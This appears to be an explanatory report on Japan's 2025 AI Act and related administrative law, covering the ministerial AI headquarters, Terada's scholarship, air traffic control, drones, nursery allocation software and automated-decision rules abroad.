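The Diet passed Japan's AI Act in May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The Act has 28 articles, of which only Article 7 effectively addresses companies, according to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026). In the official translation, companies that use AI in their business "must cooperate" with national and local measures, while citizens need only "endeavor" to do so. But Susumu Hirano, a law professor at Chuo University, says in Science Portal's *Recognizing the risks of entrusting our lives to AI* (2026) that the government told the Diet that companies, too, are only required to make their best efforts.

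Article 13 requires the government to prepare guidelines that follow international norms. Under Article 16 it analyses cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and may then give companies guidance and advice. It might investigate complaints about the Osaka company and advise it to change the software. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* adds that the government may publish a company's name if necessary. Article 16 does not mention publication but allows "other necessary measures". The company could lose more customers from the publicity than from a small fine, and a later court victory might not bring them back.

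Hirano belonged to the study group that prepared the legislation and calls the result "semi-hard law". The group wanted to avoid discouraging research and thought that many of AI's risks were still too speculative to justify penalties. The government would first enforce existing laws, find the gaps and then legislate if necessary. Japan's equal employment law similarly began without strict regulation and became tougher through amendments.

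This plan depends on somebody noticing the harm. Hirano's students failed AI job interviews without knowing why, and some felt they could do nothing about it. Hirano gives the example of software set to reject anyone with a career break of more than six months, which may exclude a woman who took leave to have a child. If she never learns the reason, she cannot complain, and the government may conclude that no new law is needed. A duty to tell applicants about the software would help produce the evidence that Hirano's group wanted before legislating.

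### A headquarters of ministers

The Prime Minister chairs the AI strategy headquarters that the Act created. The Chief Cabinet Secretary and the minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and all other ministers are members. The headquarters drafts the national AI plan and coordinates policy. It may request documents and explanations from ministries and local governments, and ask others to cooperate. Experts can advise it, but the Act does not include them as members. They had more influence earlier, through the study group that recommended the legislation.

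In its guidelines, adopted on 19 December 2025, the headquarters asks companies to govern their use of AI properly, be transparent, ensure safety, keep their services running and take care with data. The Cabinet approved the first national plan four days later. A new edition of the business guidelines followed on 31 March 2026, and on 14 July the Cabinet approved a second plan, in which it promises to review the system continuously, including the Act.

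The headquarters is well placed to coordinate because the Prime Minister can settle a disagreement between, say, the labour and communications ministries about recruitment software. But the Act gives it no power to order the Osaka company to do anything. The headquarters is also responsible for promoting AI, and the Act aims partly to make the Japanese industry more competitive. If a ministry's own AI system treated citizens unfairly, the minister responsible would be a member of the body reviewing it. An administrative commission would be better placed to criticise the government, and one like Shimpo's would also make decisions that the company could challenge.

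Terada does not appear to have published an assessment of the Act since it passed, so Terada's view of it can only be inferred from earlier work. Among the later sources, the best evidence is Terada's report on the project *トラスト可能な生成AIと法制度およびAIガバナンス体制の構築の研究*, which covers the year to March 2025. The project's plans include studying whether to create a body that assesses the risks of generative AI, and what legal framework such a body would need. The report also lists a December 2024 talk by Terada on combining soft and hard law in Japan.

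Terada would therefore probably accept the Act's reliance on guidelines for now, but consider a headquarters made up only of ministers too lacking in expertise and neutrality. These views are compatible because bodies other than ministers can issue soft law. An independent commission could write the guidelines on recruitment software, check whether the Osaka company follows them, and publish its findings.

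## AI in the work of government

Many Japanese towns are losing taxpayers and staff faster than their workload is shrinking. In the 2020 book, Terada argues that such towns should start by considering what technology could do for them. A mountain town that can't find a bus driver could try self-driving minibuses, and drones could take parcels to villages that are expensive to reach by road. Terada thinks this would give towns a good chance of keeping their services going. KAKEN lists two short articles on the subject, one from 2019 on AI and the future of local self-government and one from December 2024 for a municipal magazine in Mie Prefecture.

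Terada also argues that some judgments should stay with humans, so that AI does not weaken the constitutional rights people now have. A town can usually try a minibus that uses AI without affecting those rights, because the minibus does not determine what its passengers are entitled to. Software that decides which pensioners get a home helper could affect them. Terada does not list the judgments that should stay with humans in the book's introduction, but wants the Diet to debate the basic choices.

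Terada's concerns extend beyond individual rights. Kurokawa cites a 2019 article on AI's transitional period in which Terada worries that society may stop assuming that people act for themselves. Terada admits that thinking for oneself is hard to define, but points out that the law assumes people do it. Kurokawa applies this concern to nudges, which steer people without forcing them. For example, a city might use AI to work out which message, sent at what time, would get each resident to a cancer screening. More people might attend, but they would not notice how the city had influenced them.

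### Air traffic control

Terada's main example of work that AI cannot easily take over is air traffic control. A peer-reviewed article from 2019 and the book both cover its automation abroad and the related legal problems. In the book's introduction, Terada says full replacement is difficult because of the special nature of the work, but does not explain what makes it special or name the legal problems.

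On an average day in July 2019, about 5,200 civil flights used Japanese-managed airspace under instrument flight rules, according to a 2025 transport ministry presentation. If one of them reports a passenger with a heart attack just as a thunderstorm closes an approach route, the controller has to bring that plane forward, slow down the ones behind it and reroute others within minutes, mostly by radio.

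Pilots are legally required to follow air traffic controllers' instructions, so controllers exercise public power. Under Japan's State Redress Act, the state must pay damages when an official exercising such power unlawfully harms someone, either intentionally or negligently. If software gave a wrong instruction, victims might have to identify an official who had been negligent, perhaps the one who approved the software.

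*民営化の諸問題* (2015), Terada's article on privatisation and air traffic control, examines whether the state should do a task itself, contract out part of it or privatise it completely, and what risks each choice brings. Automation involves a similar transfer of responsibility and raises the same question, even if the state continues to run air traffic control.

Japan has since automated more of the work, but has kept the controllers. Eri Itoh's project at the University of Tokyo covers a system that sets each plane's runway time 30 to 40 minutes ahead and shows controllers which runway to assign and what speed to aim for. The transport ministry decided in 2024 to introduce it. Under the ministry's long-term plan, *CARATS2040* (MLIT, 2026), Japan will also continue work on planning a flight's whole path and timing in advance. Japan, the United States, Singapore and Thailand made test flights for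 this in 2023. The ministry is also taking on more trainee controllers.

An accident at Tokyo's Haneda airport in January 2024 shows why automation may not be enough. A landing passenger jet hit a coast guard plane on the runway, killing five of the coast guard crew. A display in the tower showed that the runway was occupied, but the controller did not notice. The ministry's safety measures now include runway monitoring and a separate post for coordinating take-offs and landings. One could also argue that a system able to order the jet to climb away would have prevented the collision.

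AI is far more capable than it was in 2019, so Terada's doubts about replacement are weaker as a technical claim. But Airspace's *Assessing the potential of artificial intelligence*, an article from the air navigation industry, names two other obstacles, certification and the way controllers and machines work together. To certify a system, a regulator needs evidence that it will behave safely in untested situations. Controllers who mostly watch a screen may also lose the skills they need when the system fails. IFATCA's *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), a working paper from the international controllers' federation, covers both skills and liability. Better AI could make certification easier, but legislators would still have to decide who is liable for a mistake.

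Air traffic controllers are an exception in a Japanese civil service that trains generalists. Yuichi Murakami studies them as specialist officials in *「専門行政官」としての航空管制官* (2026), comparing their recruitment, training and treatment with those of controllers in other countries. Japan's controllers show that the state can train and keep the kind of experts Terada wants regulators to have.

### Drones

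Terada has written about drone law since Japan introduced its first national rules in 2015, after someone landed a drone on the roof of the Prime Minister's office. KAKEN lists a 2017 comparison with other countries and a 2018 article on "drone highways", which are air routes set aside for drones. In the book, Terada considers these routes as a way to make commercial deliveries safe. Terada and Souichiro Kozuka published an English article, *The law and regulations on drones in Japan*, in 2023, soon after a major reform.

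Two statutes contain most of Japan's drone rules, according to City-Yuwa's *Japan Drone Regulation* (2025). The Civil Aeronautics Act covers registration, flight permits, certificates for drones and pilots, and penalties. The other statute restricts flights over important facilities. Amendments to the Civil Aeronautics Act took effect on 5 December 2022 and divided flights into three categories. Operators who meet certain conditions may now fly drones out of sight over populated areas without an assistant, which the law previously banned, according to Baker McKenzie's *Recent Amendments to the Civil Aeronautics Act Regarding Drone Flights*.

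If a town wants to send medicine by drone to a village across a valley, a route over forest and river can usually avoid the strictest category, but a route over the town centre cannot. Thinly populated places, where Terada sees the most need for drones, are therefore some of the easiest places to allow them.

A drone operator can sue the ministry for refusing a permit. Villagers who object to drone noise have a harder task, because they must first persuade the court that the aviation rules protect their interests. A town that wants its residents to accept drones would be wise to consult them before applying for a permit.

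### A nursery place

In Saitama City's 2017 trial, software allocated nursery places in seconds, a job that normally took staff about 1,500 hours. Kurokawa lists other places that adopted such systems, including Koriyama, Saga and Tokyo's Minato ward. In one check in northern Japan, more than 99% of the software's results matched a list staff had drawn up by hand. Staff there still handled some cases themselves, including those of children with disabilities.

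Saitama's software follows rules that people wrote. Families list the nurseries they want, and the city ranks the families by points, which they get, for instance, if both parents work full time. The software looks for an allocation consistent with this ranking. Siblings make the search harder. If a family wants both children in the same nursery and its first choice has only one place left, it may prefer two places at its second choice. That frees a place at the first nursery but takes two at the second, which may displace another family.

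The city has the legal authority to decide, not the software. Kurokawa accepts rule-based software as a tool but wants more caution with systems that change their own results as they learn, because using them resembles delegating the decision. This still allows heavy reliance on AI. Japanese officials often decide in the name of a superior who never looks at the file, and Kurokawa thinks AI could in principle play a similar part. The usual compromise is to have a human make the final judgment.

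A family refused a place also needs to know why. With software like Saitama's, staff can see which factors counted and tell a mother, for example, that the last place went to a family with two more points.

A points table cannot cover every situation. Suppose the mother turned down one nursery because her violent former husband works next door, and the table has no entry for this. Where the law gives officials discretion, applying a standard mechanically to an unusual case can be unlawful. Kurokawa says the same applies to relying on software in a case its programmers did not foresee. People tend to trust automated answers, so an official may approve the refusal without asking about the former husband. The city should use some of the 1,500 hours it saved to examine such cases.

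A decision is harder to review if the mistake is in the code. Few people can check whether the software matches the city's rules, because officials rarely know how to read code and programmers rarely know how to interpret the law. The supplier may also treat the details as a trade secret. The human judgment Terada discusses means little unless the official has enough information and time to overrule the software.

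### The rules Japan still lacks

In 2024 Terada published an article on Japan's digital reform and the role of administrative law, and spoke at the East Asian administrative law association about how digital technology, including AI, affects administrative law. The communications ministry had commissioned a study of similar problems from a panel of six other academics. The panel's report, *デジタル技術を活用した行政に関する法的課題の調査研究* (2024), is mainly about machine learning, which raises harder questions than Saitama's system.

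The panel distinguishes the cause of a decision from the reason for it. An AI tool might show that a family's postcode lowered its score, which explains how the software reached its result. But the city must also tell the family why the refusal is right, in terms they can understand. The panel therefore wants a human involved at least at the final stage, including any appeal. It also warns that if officials cannot explain a decision to their superiors or the Diet, democratic control of the administration breaks down. This supports Terada's call for parliamentary debate, and it means the Diet also needs to be able to question how the systems work after it has approved them.

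A person who makes the final decision may still have little effect on the outcome. The panel cites a Wisconsin court that allowed judges to use a secret reoffending score because they made the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice, by contrast, treated a credit score as an automated decision because it largely determined whether a bank would lend. If nursery staff accepted the software's list every time, the list would count as an automated decision under the European approach, even if staff signed it.

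Administrative law concentrates on the individual disposition, but with AI the important choices come earlier, when the authority chooses the data and designs the system. The panel suggests auditing systems before and after they go into use, possibly by an independent body within the administration. It also suggests new ways to challenge a system early. An auditor could check whether the nursery software gives full-time work the weight the city intended, and later whether it treats similar families alike. Terada's proposal in the 2020 book for an independent body to monitor the administration's decisions would fit this well, though it emphasizes the body's independence more than the panel does and gives it less specific tasks.

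Other countries already had general rules when the panel reported in March 2024, and Japan had none specifically for automated decisions:

| Country | Rule for automated decisions |
|---|---|
| Germany | A statute must allow full automation, and the decision must leave no room for discretion. |
| South Korea | A 2021 law sets similar conditions. |
| Finland | Humans must write the processing rules in advance. The authority must give reasons and disclose the automation. |
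| Canada | Authorities assess a system's impact on a four-level scale that determines the safeguards. |

The German rule would not let a city fully automate the allocation of nursery places if staff had discretion to take a violent former husband into account. Scholars read the Finnish law as excluding machine learning from automated decisions, though officials may use it to support their own decisions.

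The panel recommends guidelines for now and legislation in the longer term, much like Terada's approach to AI in general. It considers democratic approval desirable for important decisions even when AI only assists. It also argues against avoiding AI altogether for fear of unfairness, because a shrinking workforce will leave some laws unenforced, which also treats people unequally. The panel's argument resembles Terada's case for trying technology in small towns, but it is stronger for jobs nobody is available to do than for decisions that staff can still make.

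### The pandemic and medical data

In October 2024 Terada gave a talk in Taiwan on efforts to use AI during the pandemic and the limits of that use. The main example was the contact-tracing app COCOA, which the health ministry released in June 2020. Phones exchanged anonymous codes by Bluetooth, and if a user registered a positive test, the app was supposed to alert people who had been close by. For about four months, a fault kept many people with Android phones from getting alerts.

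The COCOA app's problems had little to do with AI. The ministry found in its own review that it had too few staff with the relevant knowledge and that nobody had tested the app properly. The case is therefore better evidence for Terada's demand for expert officials than for the limits of AI. A town that buys nursery software runs the same risk if nobody there can test it.

In a 2024 article in the law journal *Die Öffentliche Verwaltung*, Terada, Geminn and Tatsumi compared pandemic administration in Japan and Germany. German authorities often closed businesses by binding order, which owners could challenge in court. The Japanese government relied heavily on requests, so owners there usually had no binding decision to challenge. People would usually face the same problem if officials used AI to choose whom to send requests or advice.

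Terada's peer-reviewed 2022 chapter, written in English, deals with Japan's law on anonymised medical data for research. The law lets a hospital notify patients that it plans to share their records and, unless they object, pass the records to a government-certified company, which removes identifying details before researchers get the data. A patient who overlooks the notice has not really made a choice. The chapter appeared in a book about autonomy and "digital determination", a theme close to Terada's concern for people who act for themselves.

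### The project on trust in generative AI

Terada leads a government-funded project on generative AI that began in the second half of fiscal 2024 and can run for up to three and a half years. According to Terada's report for that first year, the project has three groups. Terada leads the group on system design. Takehiro Ohya, who chaired the communications ministry's panel, leads the legal group, and the social psychologist Tetsushi Tanibe leads the group that will run surveys.

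Suppose a resident asks a city chatbot whether she qualifies for a child allowance. It wrongly answers no, and she misses the deadline. The design group is studying a service between the model and the user that would assess the answer and show her how far to rely on it. The legal group is examining who is liable for wrong answers and what counts as a correct one. The survey group plans to study whether people trust such systems, what biases the output may create in society, and how people can learn to judge answers. Each group is supposed to revise its work every year in response to the others.

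Besides the possible risk-assessment body, the plans include a checklist for users. The checklist could remind a resident to confirm a chatbot's answer with the city, but she can't test the chatbot herself. An assessment body could ask it hundreds of questions about allowances and publish the error rate. Terada has not yet decided who would run the body or what powers it would have.

The first year produced little evidence on these questions. The project held workshops of 10 to 20 participants on Korean AI law and false information, but also on bankruptcy and China's digital currency. Its members published three papers, none of them peer-reviewed, and were still designing the surveys. No later report appears to be public.
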